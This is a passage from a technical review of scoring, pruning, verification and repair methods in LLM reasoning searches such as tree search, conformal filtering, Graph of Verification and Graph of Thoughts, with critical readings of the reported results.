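A more elaborate search bases more decisions on scores, so a poor scorer has more chances to misdirect it. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, compared tree search with re-ranking, in which the model writes several complete answers and the program returns the one with the highest score. The model, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries and short Python programs for math problems. To control the scorer's accuracy, they started with one that had access to the right answers and inverted its scores in a chosen share of cases.

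Re-ranking improved steadily as the scorer became more accurate. Tree search did worse than re-ranking at 80% accuracy and below, and overtook it at around 90%. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower. When CodeLlama-13B scored its own queries on Bird, a hard set of database questions, re-ranking took 17 seconds per question and tree search took 296. Most of the extra time went into completing each partial program so that the scorer could judge a whole one. In preliminary trials without this step, the models struggled to evaluate partial programs, and any graph that scores unfinished work may have the same problem.

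Most models of the time fell short of 90% accuracy at telling a correct program from a wrong one. CodeLlama-13B scored the correct program higher in 49% to 62% of pairs, depending on the task. GPT-4-Turbo reached about 76% on database queries and 94% on math, but Chen and colleagues left it out of the full search experiments because of its cost, so they never tested tree search with the only unaided model that had passed the 90% threshold.

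Giving the scorer the results of running the programs made it much more accurate. On Spider, an easier set of database questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy as a scorer rose from 67% to 90%. Even so, tree search answered 66% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% for re-ranking. Tree search had a statistically significant lead only on Spider, and only when the scorer had access to the right answers, with 76.2% against 71.0% for re-ranking. Chen and colleagues also found that, when their best scorers were used, 50% to 67% of the questions that re-ranking got right and tree search got wrong, depending on the task, were cases where the scorer had rated a wrong program higher than a correct one.

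The 90% figure comes from those tasks and that search method, and may not hold for others. Later measurements don't suggest that small models have closed the gap, since most of the models in Woo and colleagues' study did little better than guessing. Current frontier models may well pass 90% on tasks like these, but better scores would improve re-ranking too.

### Three ways to score a step

Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, had the model judge each step as it wrote a solution. The confidence score for each step is its P(True). For a chain with steps *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the total score is

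*E* = Π *P*(*s_t*)^λ × *C*(*s_t*)^(1−λ),

where *P* is the probability that the model assigned to the text of the step, *C* is its confidence that the step is correct, and λ sets their relative weight. Suppose one candidate step has *P* = 0.6 and *C* = 0.4, and another has *P* = 0.2 and *C* = 0.9. At λ = 0.5 the more probable step wins by 0.49 to 0.42. At λ = 0.2 the more trusted step wins by 0.67 to 0.43.

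The program then selects *k* of the *nk* chains at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(*E*/τ). When τ is close to zero, this becomes ordinary beam search. A larger τ lets some lower-scoring chains survive, so a correct chain with one underrated step is more likely to be kept. The program can lower τ at every step so that the randomness doesn't build up.

On the GSM8K math problems, with the model Codex writing its steps as Python code, the search raised accuracy from 72.0% to 80.2% but increased token use from about 300 to 27,700 per problem. Self-consistency, a simple vote, reached 80.4% at these settings with 7,400 tokens, about a quarter as many. With several chains, the search reached 85.5% but used 550,000 tokens. With Llama-2, a version of the search that used fewer tokens solved 46.1% of the problems using 12,600 tokens, while self-consistency solved 41.8% using 13,900.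 On commonsense questions, it did worse than the chain-of-thought baseline at a comparable token count.

Chen, Hu and Hong (2025), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, scored reasoning steps using the model's internal activations instead of its stated judgement. They trained a probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, to tell correct steps from wrong ones. Probes on the best heads were up to 85% accurate. Another classifier combined the activations of the most informative heads into a confidence score, and beam search kept the steps with the highest scores. They report better results than self-consistency and Xie and colleagues' search on mathematical, symbolic and commonsense tasks.

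Like other probes, this one is trained on labelled examples, in this case thousands of reasoning steps. GPT-4o wrote the wrong steps for the math training set after being given the correct solution and told to introduce errors. A model's own mistakes may look different inside the network from these deliberate errors, especially when its activations contain no sign that they are mistakes.

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, still have the model judge its own work, but they ask it the narrower question of how much each step has added. Their program searches for answers that require several web searches or other tool calls. After each step, the program adds the model's estimate to the value of the parent node. If the new value passes a threshold, the model writes a final answer. If it has risen but is still below the threshold, the search continues from there. If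 it hasn't risen, the program tries a different approach.

The program chooses the next node at random, with weights *V*^(1/*r*), where *V* is the node's value and *r* is the share of the budget left. Two nodes with values of 0.8 and 0.4 start with chances of 67% and 33%. When a quarter of the budget remains, the chances are 94% and 6%. This is a soft form of pruning, because a weak node remains available but becomes less likely to be chosen as the budget shrinks.

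Across four sets of questions, Li and colleagues found that this search on a small budget beat parallel sampling with four times the resources. Scoring progress should help when a model gives every state a high score, but small overestimates add up. If the model overestimates the progress at each step by 0.05, the value is 0.3 too high after six steps, and the program may answer too soon. Li and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the search will reach an answer within a finite budget, though not that the answer will be right.

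### Thresholds with a guarantee

A developer with labelled examples can use them to set a threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that guarantees an error rate, instead of guessing. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to graphs of claims that depend on one another.

Dependencies matter because a true claim may become useless without its support. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) cites the proof that √2 is irrational, where the claim that *p*² is even makes sense only if the text keeps the earlier claim that *p*² = 2*q*². Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore require every claim in the output to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it, a requirement they call coherent factuality.

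Their procedure has five steps:

1. A model splits an answer into claims and draws a graph of which claims depend on which.
2. Each claim gets a risk score. In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote five other answers to the question, and a claim had a low risk if it appeared in most of them.
3. For any threshold, the program keeps the claims at or below it, then removes every claim that has lost one of its ancestors in the graph.
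4. On a set of labelled answers, the program raises the threshold until an error gets in, and records the risk level at which this first happens for each answer.
5. It uses these levels to set a threshold for new answers.

Suppose there are 19 labelled answers and the user accepts an error rate of 10%. The program sorts the 19 levels and takes the second lowest, say 0.30. For a new answer, it keeps only claims with a risk below 0.30. The result can contain an error only if the new answer's level is below 0.30, which would make it one of the two lowest of all 20 levels. If each position is equally likely, the chance is 2 in 20, or 10%.

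Suppose the new answer claims that a contract began on 1 March (risk 0.10), runs for a year (0.35), and ends on the last day of February (0.20). The program drops the claim about length because of its risk, then drops the end date, which depends on the length.

For an accepted error rate α, the filtered output is coherently factual with a probability of at least 1 − α. This requires the labelled answers and the new one to be statistically interchangeable (exchangeable), as they would be if they came at random from the same source. The scores don't have to be calibrated or even good, but the program has to remove more claims when they are bad. With *n* labelled answers, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1), provided that the graphs capture the dependencies adequately and every original answer contains an error.

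The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the error rate could be 2% on easy ones and 30% on hard ones. An empty output always satisfies it. A small set of labelled answers also limits how strong the guarantee can be. With 19 answers, it cannot exceed 95% at any threshold, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99 answers.

The minimum probability holds whatever the quality of the graph, provided the labels are right. Rubin-Toles and colleagues had people label claims in two ways. People either judged whole sets of claims directly or judged each claim on the assumption that its ancestors in the graph were true. The second method takes less work but relies on the graph. If the graph leaves out a dependency, this method may label an unsupported claim as correct, and the guarantee would then not ensure that the claims are actually supported. On MATH, a set of competition problems,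 thresholds based on these claim-by-claim labels still met the target when the researchers checked them against the direct judgements.

At 90% factuality, the method kept close to 80% of the claims on MATH. An earlier conformal method that filtered each claim separately missed its targets under the stricter definition. However, only 64% of the error-free outputs at α = 0.1 contained a correct final answer, and the rest left the problem unsolved. GPT-4o also struggled to draw graphs for long answers. For biographies, where facts rarely depend on one another, its graphs were nonsensical and contained loops.

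In a graph of thoughts, the labelled examples would have to go through the same process as new inputs. If the program filters the best of five candidates, the developer should also calibrate on winners from groups of five, because their scores are inflated in the same way. A new model or a new type of contract would require new labels. Calibrating the finished output would also be better than calibrating each node. Eight nodes with a 90% guarantee each would guarantee only a 20% chance that all eight are right, since their 10% error rates could add up to 80%.

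If the tolerated error rate is very low, scores may not allow any pruning. *TERMINATOR* (2026) tests an earlier method that stops a chain of thought when a probe's score passes a cut-off derived from the tolerated risk. At the smallest tolerated risk, 1%, the cut-off was 1.0 and the reasoning got no shorter.

### Removing redundant reflections

Pruning can also target thoughts that are correct but unnecessary. Reasoning models often check their work repeatedly. In *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this less often. They cut existing reasoning traces into chunks at words such as "wait". Another model then turned the chunks into a graph, linked each node to the ones it relied on, and labelled each node as "progress" or "review".

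A program removed a review node if it had fewer than two descendants or lay in the last 10% of the graph's depth, then turned the remaining nodes back into ordinary text. Yuan and colleagues trained the model on this text, then trained it to prefer correct traces with less review, and finally used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and penalised length. The trained model writes shorter reasoning, with no pruning at run time.

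Over five sets of math problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model used 43% fewer tokens on average, and its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 61.0%. A 1.5-billion-parameter version used 36% fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose from 46.7% to 49.9%. But the smaller model's accuracy fell from 30.8% to 26.7% on AIME 2024, one of the harder sets. The graph doesn't account for the whole reduction in tokens, because the last stage of training penalised long answers directly.

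The rule for removing a review node depends only on the node's position and label, not on whether the check was worthwhile. When a check finds no error, often no later node builds on it, so it looks redundant afterwards, but the model couldn't have known the result in advance. A late check that does find an error may also fall in the last 10%. The higher average accuracy suggests that most of the removed checks were unnecessary on these problems. It is weaker evidence that late checks can be safely removed when merging contracts, where a final read-through may be the only step that catches a missing clause.

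## How checks repair and complete the graph

Pruning only removes thoughts. If every candidate for a node is wrong, or the graph lacks a node needed for the answer, the program has to get the model to write something new. The table shows four ways to do this for a contract summary.

| Response | When it is suitable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refine the thought | It is mostly right and the check names the fault | The fee is right but the currency is missing |
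| Generate it again | The check shows only that it is wrong | A list of duties fails a check that gives no reason |
| Add a premise or subtask | Nothing in the graph supports it | The summary gives a deadline for notice, but no node gives the notice period |
| Return to an earlier node | It follows from its parents, but a parent is wrong | The end date is wrong because the length is wrong |

*KG-Reasoner* (2026) trains a model to go back in this way while it searches a database of linked facts. If the model has followed the path 1 → 2 → 4 → 5 and judges that 5 is unsuitable, it returns to 4 and tries another neighbour. If no neighbour of 4 is suitable, it returns to 2.

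Missing nodes are harder to detect than wrong ones because checking each existing node can't reveal a missing one. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) had nine models write reasoning graphs for questions that take two to four steps. Llama-3.1-70B's most common fault was writing fewer steps than the reference graph, which it did for 35% of the questions. A program therefore also needs a check that compares the finished graph with the original task.

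### Repairing a node and everything built on it

Suppose a contract starts on 1 January 2027, runs for 18 months, costs €500 a month and states a total price of €9,000. The model misreads the length as 12 months.

| Node | Parents | First run | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Start | none | 1 January 2027 | unchanged |
| B. Length | none | 12 months | 18 months |
| C. End | A, B | 31 December 2027 | 30 June 2028 |
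| D. Monthly fee | none | €500 | unchanged |
| E. Payment | B, C, D | €6,000 in total by 31 December 2027 | €9,000 in total by 30 June 2028 |

A final check compares E with the contract and finds the wrong total. The repair then has five steps:

1. The program looks for the source of the fault. It checks E's ancestors against the contract, parents before children, until it finds a node that is wrong although all its parents are right. A passes and B fails.
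2. The model writes B again, and the program checks the new version before using it.
3. The program marks every descendant of B as out of date. These are C and E.
4. It runs C again with the new text of B in the prompt and checks the result, then does the same for E.
5. It keeps A and D, which don't depend on B.

C and E have to run again because the model wrote them from the old text of B. If the program repaired only E, the model might correct the total to €9,000 and leave the date at 31 December 2027. The earlier checks on C and E no longer count. C passed because its end date follows from a length of 12 months, which is no longer the premise. Any spare candidates for C are useless for the same reason. If rerunning a node produces exactly the same text, the program doesn't have to rerun its children unless another of their parents changed.

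The number of calls needed to fix a fault depends on where it occurs. In the 64-digit sorting plan described earlier, replacing one faulty part of 16 digits means repeating five sorts, ten merges of that part with its neighbour, ten final merges and ten repairs, for a total of 35 of the 61 calls. The 2023 plan avoids this repetition by repairing only the final list, on which no other thought depends.

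Several newer systems focus on finding the source of a fault. *DenoiseFlow* (2026) traces a failure back through the dependency graph to the node that most influenced it, then reruns the workflow from that node. *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom* (2026) selects a small connected group of suspect nodes, then gives the model only those nodes, their errors and their dependencies. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) compares several reasoning graphs for one question, finds the claim on which they disagree, and has a model check that claim against the original problem alone. Like other methods based on agreement, it misses mistakes that all the graphs share.

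Confidence scores can also help locate the source of an error. Liu and colleagues ranked the intermediate nodes of wrong answers from least to most confident, and the node where the error began came first in 70% of cases. However, the graphs were small, so even a random ranking would often have put that node first.

### Graph of Verification

*Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find the first error in a finished solution without training a special checker. Each statement becomes a node, and an edge runs from each statement to any statement that uses it directly. The graph has no loops, because a statement in a loop would help support itself.

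In one of their examples, the problem is to find the price of snowshoes for six sled dogs at $12 a pair. The solution counts 24 legs, treats each pair as being for one leg, and arrives at 24 pairs and $288. The graph has three premises (four legs per dog, six dogs, $12 a pair) and three conclusions (24 legs, 24 pairs, $288). The node "24 legs" has two parents, "four legs per dog" and "six dogs".

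The program puts the nodes in a topological order, so that every node comes after its parents. The snowshoe graph has ten such orders, and any of them works. A model then checks each node in a separate call. A node is valid if all its parents are valid and the model accepts the step from them. The program stops at the first rejection. The model found no error when it read the whole snowshoe solution at once, but when it checked one node at a time, it rejected "24 pairs" because a pair covers two legs. The right answer is 12 pairs and $144.

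In each check, the model must receive the node's parents, and it may also receive other earlier statements that have already passed. A short context contains less to distract the model but relies on the graph having no missing edges. Including more statements is safer if an edge is missing, but it uses more tokens.

A user can also group consecutive nodes into a block, such as a paragraph or a step in a proof, and have the model check the whole block in one call. Larger blocks mean fewer calls, but errors are harder to pinpoint. If a single block contains the whole solution, the method becomes an ordinary whole-solution check.

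Fang and colleagues first tested single-node checks on number triangles. Each triangle starts with a row of four-digit numbers, and each further row contains the sums of neighbouring numbers in the row above, until one number remains. Half of the triangles had one wrong digit in a sum. The F1 score combines the share of correct solutions that the model accepts with the share of faulty ones in which it finds the first error. With eight starting numbers (28 additions), Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 score of 49.5 when checking whole solutions and 98.1 when checking one addition at a time. With two starting numbers (one addition), splitting the check did not help this model.

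This is an easy case for the method because the test contained no numbers copied wrongly from the row above. The model would have missed such errors, since it received only one addition per call. Qwen2.5-32B also wrote about 2,800 tokens per triangle when checking single additions, compared with about 150 when checking whole solutions. Some of the gain may therefore come from doing the arithmetic in full, which a longer whole-solution check might also achieve.

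The other test used 2,400 written solutions to math problems from ProcessBench, in which people had marked the first error. Each paragraph was a block, and the model received all the earlier paragraphs. The table shows the results for the hardest problems, which come from OlympiadBench. The result of the whole-solution check is before each arrow, and the result of the paragraph check is after it.

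| Model | Right solutions accepted (%) | First errors found (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0 → 74.9 | 25.4 → 30.1 | 32.7 → 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 90.0 → 79.9 | 22.4 → 55.0 | 35.9 → 65.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.0 → 64.6 | 30.9 → 57.0 | 46.0 → 60.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.1 → 67.2 | 47.3 → 57.6 | 56.8 → 62.0 |

All four models found more errors when checking by paragraph, but three of them also rejected more correct solutions, and every false rejection would trigger an unnecessary repair. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct. At the rates for Llama-3.3-70B, checking by paragraph would find the first error in about 11 of the 20 wrong solutions but reject 28 correct ones. Checking whole solutions would find the first error in about 6 wrong solutions and reject 8 correct ones. The F1 score doesn't account for how common correct solutions are, so it can't show which check is better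 for a given task.

The ProcessBench results also provide little evidence about graphs. The program checked each paragraph in written order, along with everything before it, so it didn't need a graph of which paragraphs depended on which. PARC, an earlier method that first has a model extract the premises of each step, did worse, scoring 66.5 with Qwen2.5-32B on the MATH problems, compared with 72.7 for the paragraph check. The evidence therefore favours checking in pieces, but not extracting a graph from ordinary prose.

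Checking solutions in pieces cost 3.6 times as much as checking them whole on simple word problems, and 9.5 times as much on the triangle problems. Fang and colleagues leave repair to future work.

### When the graph omits a dependency

Another of their examples shows what can happen when a list of checks is incomplete. A runner starts in first place, falls back five places, moves up two, falls back three and moves up one, finishing sixth. The solution correctly puts the runner in sixth after the first change, but then wrongly in eighth, 11th and 12th. The printed list of checks omits the move to eighth, probably by oversight. A program following that list would accept 11th, which does follow from eighth, and report an error at 12th. If it repaired only that step, the answer would become 10th, and every check on the list would pass.

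A missing edge does similar damage. If the contract graph lacked the edge from B to C, the program would correct the length but keep the old end date, and E would give the right total with the wrong date. An extra edge is less serious because it only makes the program rerun a node unnecessarily. Missing edges are more likely when a model reconstructs the graph afterwards than when the program takes the edges from stored prompts.

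Liu and colleagues measured how often models get the edges right. When the researchers supplied the steps and asked only for the edges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the reference graph exactly for 98.6% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B for 77.8%. Llama often skipped an intermediate step by drawing an edge straight to the final answer. When the models had to write the whole graph themselves, Claude recovered 89% of the dependencies and Llama 61%. Some questions have more than one valid graph, so not every difference from the reference is an error.

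They also tested 446 of Llama's well-formed graphs that had wrong edges. When a program used those edges to choose the inputs for each step, the answers' average word overlap with the correct ones was 0.599, compared with 0.657 with the right edges. When the prompt only listed the edges, the overlap was about the same either way. A repair program acts on the edges, so it risks the larger drop.

### Can a model correct itself?

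Even with a perfect graph, the model may replace a right thought with a wrong one. Suppose a share *a* of the answers is right at first. If revision fixes a share *r* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *d* of the right ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*r* − *ad*.

When 90% of the initial answers are right, revision improves accuracy only if *r* is more than nine times *d*. Revising every answer can therefore lower accuracy most for models that are already accurate, which is one reason to revise only low-confidence answers.

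*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known negative result. Models reviewed and revised their answers without outside feedback. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on the GSM8K math problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. Earlier studies had found gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which kept the model from changing right answers to wrong ones.

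Some other gains came from a poor first prompt. In one earlier test, the model had to write text that included a given set of concepts, and self-correction raised the score from 44 to 67. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt instead of leaving them for the feedback stage, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on puzzles whose answers a program can check. When GPT-4 criticised its own work, its accuracy at colouring graphs fell from 16% to 2%, largely because it rejected almost every correct colouring. Self-criticism also lowered its accuracy on the Game of 24 and on a disguised version of Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks, but raised it from 40% to 55% on ordinary Blocksworld.

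When a program checked the answers, the details of the feedback mattered much less. GPT-4 solved 40% of colouring tasks when it received the same task up to 15 times until the checker accepted an answer, and 37% when the program named the first error after each attempt. Blocksworld was an exception, where GPT-4 solved 68% with repeated attempts and 87% with feedback. With a reliable checker, generating a thought again is often as good as refining it.

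Tests on newer models narrow the objection. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models without outside feedback. The table shows the results for two of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro. The tasks are finding values that make a logical formula true (SAT), multiple-choice reasoning puzzles (BBEH), and expert-level multiple-choice questions (HLE).

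| Task | Model | Accuracy before → after (%) | Share of right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 0% |
| SAT | Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 0% |
| BBEH | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 38% |
| BBEH | Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0 → 85.1 | 3% |
| HLE | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 77% |
| HLE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 → 35.4 | 27% |

On SAT, the model can test its answer against each part of the formula, and revision made almost no right answers wrong. On the other tasks, revision made many right answers wrong, though some of the 11% of HLE questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 first got right were probably lucky guesses. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with sampling several fresh answers using the same amount of compute, so the gains don't show that revision is the best use of the extra calls.

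A model also needs clear instructions for checking its work against rules. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro repeatedly check and revise its Blocksworld plans. Accuracy rose from about 56% to 79.5% when the prompt contained the rules and three-step instructions for checking each action's conditions and writing out the resulting state. Accuracy reached 74.4% without the rules, 64.0% without the three-step instructions as well, and 57.5% when the prompt no longer asked for an action-by-action check. The model dates from 2024, so these figures don't show how much such instructions matter to a reasoning model.

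Reasoning models already review their work before they reply. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that, in eight such models, over 90% of the reflections after a first candidate answer merely confirmed it. These reflections used between 17% and 48% of the tokens, depending on the dataset, and improved accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. More encouragingly, *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that even models without reasoning training could recover from errors that the researchers inserted. But models may be less able to detect their own errors.

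Models correct themselves much better when they apply explicit rules one at a time, and a graph can support this by giving each node a narrow check. The claim that models can't correct themselves is therefore too broad, though the warning still applies to a node such as "this clause is fair to both sides".

### When format repair looks like self-correction

Some apparent self-correction doesn't change the answer. To measure accuracy, a program has to extract the answer from the model's text. If the text breaks off early or puts the answer in the wrong place, the program counts the answer as wrong. A revision that gives the same answer in a form the program can read then looks like a correction.

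Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated this effect from real changes of answer. Each model answered a question, then reviewed and revised its answer up to twice. The change in accuracy is the sum of three parts:

- the **content** part, from questions where the program could read both answers,
- **format recovery**, where it could read only the revised answer and that answer was right,
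- **format loss**, where it could read only the first answer and that answer was right.

The main study covered 29 combinations of model and task, using Gemma-4-12B and four Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. The Qwen models ran with reasoning mode off. The table gives results in percentage points for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Model | Total change | Content | Format recovery | Format loss |
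|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | +8.0 | −2.3 | +10.7 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | +10.5 | 0.0 | +10.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +14.5 | +0.7 | +13.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | +4.0 | 0.0 | +4.0 | 0.0 |

The 2-billion-parameter model seems to have improved by 8 points, but among the answers the program could read both before and after revision, revision did more harm than good. The two smallest models lost between 2.3 and 5.3 points on content in five of their six combinations. Most larger models hardly changed their readable answers. Short trivia questions were an exception, where the 4-billion-parameter model gained 3 points on content.

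Format problems can also make revision look harmful. An earlier set of prompts often led to text that broke off before the answer, and with those prompts the 2-billion-parameter model appeared to lose 5.3 points on MMLU instead of gaining 8. Some older negative results may have the same cause, though Chen and colleagues didn't reanalyse those studies.

An answer that becomes readable may also have changed, so they ran a further test. They kept the reasoning that the models had already written and restricted the final answer to valid symbols, such as the letters of the options, which made every answer readable. For the 9-billion-parameter model on MMLU, the apparent gain shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3. Across the six combinations in which more than 8% of the first answers had been unreadable, the restriction closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the content part. The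 abstract presents this median as a result for all 14 combinations tested. The remaining gap could reflect real improvements or the fact that forcing an answer is itself a new request to the model.

Two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, gained 8 to 27.5 points in total, but the content part of that gain was exactly zero on every task. The program couldn't read 22% to 49% of their first answers, so the content figures leave out many questions, possibly the hardest. Chen and colleagues also developed their three-part split after seeing the first results. The study is strong evidence that format can account for most of a measured gain, but it doesn't show how much of the gain in other studies came from format. Stav and colleagues, for example, report accuracy before and after revision without this split.

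The distinction is especially important when an output must follow a schema, a fixed specification of fields and types. Suppose a model writes 100 contract records, of which 20 aren't valid JSON and 60 are valid and correct. After revision, all 100 are valid and 72 are correct. If 14 of the 20 repaired records are correct, then the number of correct records among the 80 that were already valid has fallen from 60 to 58. Reporting only the 12-point overall improvement would hide that loss.

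Format repair is still useful because other software can't read an invalid record. But the model doesn't need to reconsider the content to fix the format, and if asked to, it could change correct values. The program can instead restrict the output to valid symbols, or use a narrow repair prompt with instructions to make the smallest possible structural edit and add no new facts, as in *EDGE* (2026). After a repair, the program can keep the nodes that depend on the repaired one if only its format changed, but it has to rerun them if a value changed.

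A valid output can also be worse than the invalid one it replaced. In *Graph Repairs with Large Language Models* (2025), models had to fix rule violations in a graph of data. With one version of the prompt, phi4's repairs all satisfied the rule, so a program that checked only the rule would have accepted them, but none was correct. All but two deleted the information that a person was taking a medication.

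## What the sorting, counting and merging experiments show

Besta and colleagues tested their method in 2023 on four tasks. The model had to sort digits, find the numbers two sets share, count how often a text names each country, and merge four short non-disclosure agreements into one. They used GPT-3.5 because their budget was limited. They also tried Llama-2, but it was usually worse and too slow to give them enough samples. They ran each method on 100 inputs per task, or 50 for the merging task.

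"Graph of Thoughts: Solving Elaborate Problems with Large Language Models" compares the graph with a direct prompt, a single chain of thought and two trees. The wide tree requested many candidates per round over a few rounds, while the deep tree requested fewer per round over more rounds. The table shows how much lower the graph's median error was on the sorting task.

| Digits to sort | Compared with | Reduction in median error |
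|---|---|---|
| 32 | deep tree | negligible |
| 64 | deep tree | 61% |
| 64 | single chain | 65% |
| 64 | direct prompt | 83% |
| 128 | deep tree | 69% |
| 128 | wide tree | 62% |

The graph always cost less than the wide tree (over 31% less when sorting 128 digits) and about as much as the deep tree. It cost much more than a chain, since the published plan for 64 digits makes 71 calls and a chain needs only one. (The simplified run described earlier makes 61 because it omits the repairs to the two intermediate merges.) On cost, therefore, only the comparison with the trees is roughly fair.

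The graph also did better than the tree in Fricke and colleagues' later measurements on 128 digits, though by less. Its average number of mistakes was 31% lower, half the reduction in median mistakes that Besta and colleagues found when they compared the graph with the wide tree.

### Who scored the thoughts

The four tasks used very different scorers, and in each task the score that guided the search was also the measure of success.

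| Task | Scorer | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | program | order and digit counts, computed from the input list |
| Set intersection | program | extra, missing and duplicated numbers, compared with the correct intersection |
| Keyword counting | program | differences from the correct count for each country |
| Merging contracts | the same model | its own ratings of redundancy and retained information |

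In SPCL's code for sorting, the scorer is a function that counts errors, and a separate operation at the end compares the result with the right answer. The published plans for set intersection have the same two steps, but the intersection score is defined by the correct intersection, so the scorer needs the answer during the search. A program that can compute this score has already solved the task, and the model only has to produce a matching candidate.

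The counting task shows how much such a scorer can contribute. In the run Besta and colleagues print in full, the model split a text with 30 mentions of countries into four paragraphs and counted the mentions in each paragraph ten times. The program kept the best count for each paragraph, and the model then added the four counts correctly. The table compares the errors in the counts the program kept with those in the model's most common reply and in an average reply.

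| Paragraph | Average of ten replies | Most common reply | Reply kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6.6 | 7 | 2 |

For the second paragraph, seven of the ten replies gave the same wrong count, and the program picked the only reply with a single error. A vote would have picked the common reply and ended with seven errors in total, slightly worse than choosing at random. The graph made two errors in this run because its scorer had the correct counts, and a user without them could not expect the same result.

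The printed intersection run is similar. Two of five replies were right for one half of the split set, and one of five for the other half. Choosing at random would have given a correct final answer 8% of the time (0.4 × 0.2), but the scorer picked a correct reply for each half. Part of this selection could be done without knowing the correct answer, since three of the wrong replies merely listed 14 twice, which a program can detect.

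Sorting is a fairer test because order and digit counts are easy to check without a sorted copy of the list. Many real tasks have similar checks, such as running a program's tests. But the sorting results still assume an error-free scorer.

### Contracts that the model rated itself

For the contracts, the model rated each draft from 0 to 10 for lack of redundancy and for retained information. The program averaged three replies for each rating and took the harmonic mean of the two averages. The harmonic mean is low if either rating is low, so a draft that keeps all the information but repeats much of it still gets a low score.

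In the printed run, these ratings seem too generous for that safeguard to work well. The model wrote five merged drafts. The winning draft, which scored 6.87, was essentially the four contracts pasted one after another. It named the governing law four times and set three different penalties for a breach. The score is the harmonic mean of the retention and redundancy ratings, and retention can't exceed 10, so the draft's average redundancy rating must have been at least 5.2. On the scoring prompt's scale, 0 means that at least half of the information is redundant.

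The model then made five attempts to merge the three best drafts into a new one. None of the results scored above 6.87, so the program discarded all five. Merging, the operation that distinguishes a graph from a tree, contributed nothing to the final contract in this run. The improvement came from the last step, in which the model revised the pasted draft ten times. Seven revisions scored lower, one scored the same and two scored higher, with the best scoring 7.78.

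The winning revision is much shorter and better organised than the pasted draft, but it omits the duty to return or destroy confidential information, the exclusion for information that is already public, the $295,000 penalty, and the names of two companies. Two of the three scoring replies still gave it 10 for retention, which the prompt defines as keeping all information. The third gave it 8 and listed the exclusion as missing, but also listed non-competition clauses from two contracts that had none.

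These three replies also differ from one another, with harmonic means of 6.2, 8.9 and 8.2. That spread implies a standard error of about 0.8 for an average of three, while the ten revisions' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.65. Three replies give a very rough estimate of the standard error, but noise in the ratings could account for most of the ranking.

Besta and colleagues' claim that the graph improved merging has weaker support than their claim about sorting. The merging experiment shows that a search guided by the model's ratings ended with drafts that the same model rated higher. Selecting the highest-rated drafts would raise the ratings somewhat even if every draft were equally good.

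### Enhancing Graph of Thoughts

Shin and Kim (2025), in *Enhancing Graph of Thought*, present a version in which the model does all the evaluation. They call it Enhancing Graph of Thoughts. It starts with one call in which the model proposes a method for solving the task and a way to evaluate answers. For sorting, the model proposed the quicksort algorithm and checks of the list's order and contents. Each node in the graph then has three steps:

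1. **Answer.** The model solves the whole problem and explains its solution.
2. **Evaluation.** In a separate call, the model scores the answer from 0 to 100 and gives reasons.
3. **Rationale.** The model combines the explanation and the evaluation into a list of problems, leaving out whatever went well. Where the two disagree, it marks the point for another check.

The graph has three starting nodes. Each later node receives the lists of problems from every node in the layer above, and a final call uses the last layer's lists to write the answer. Because the graph merges criticisms instead of partial answers, the task doesn't have to be divisible.

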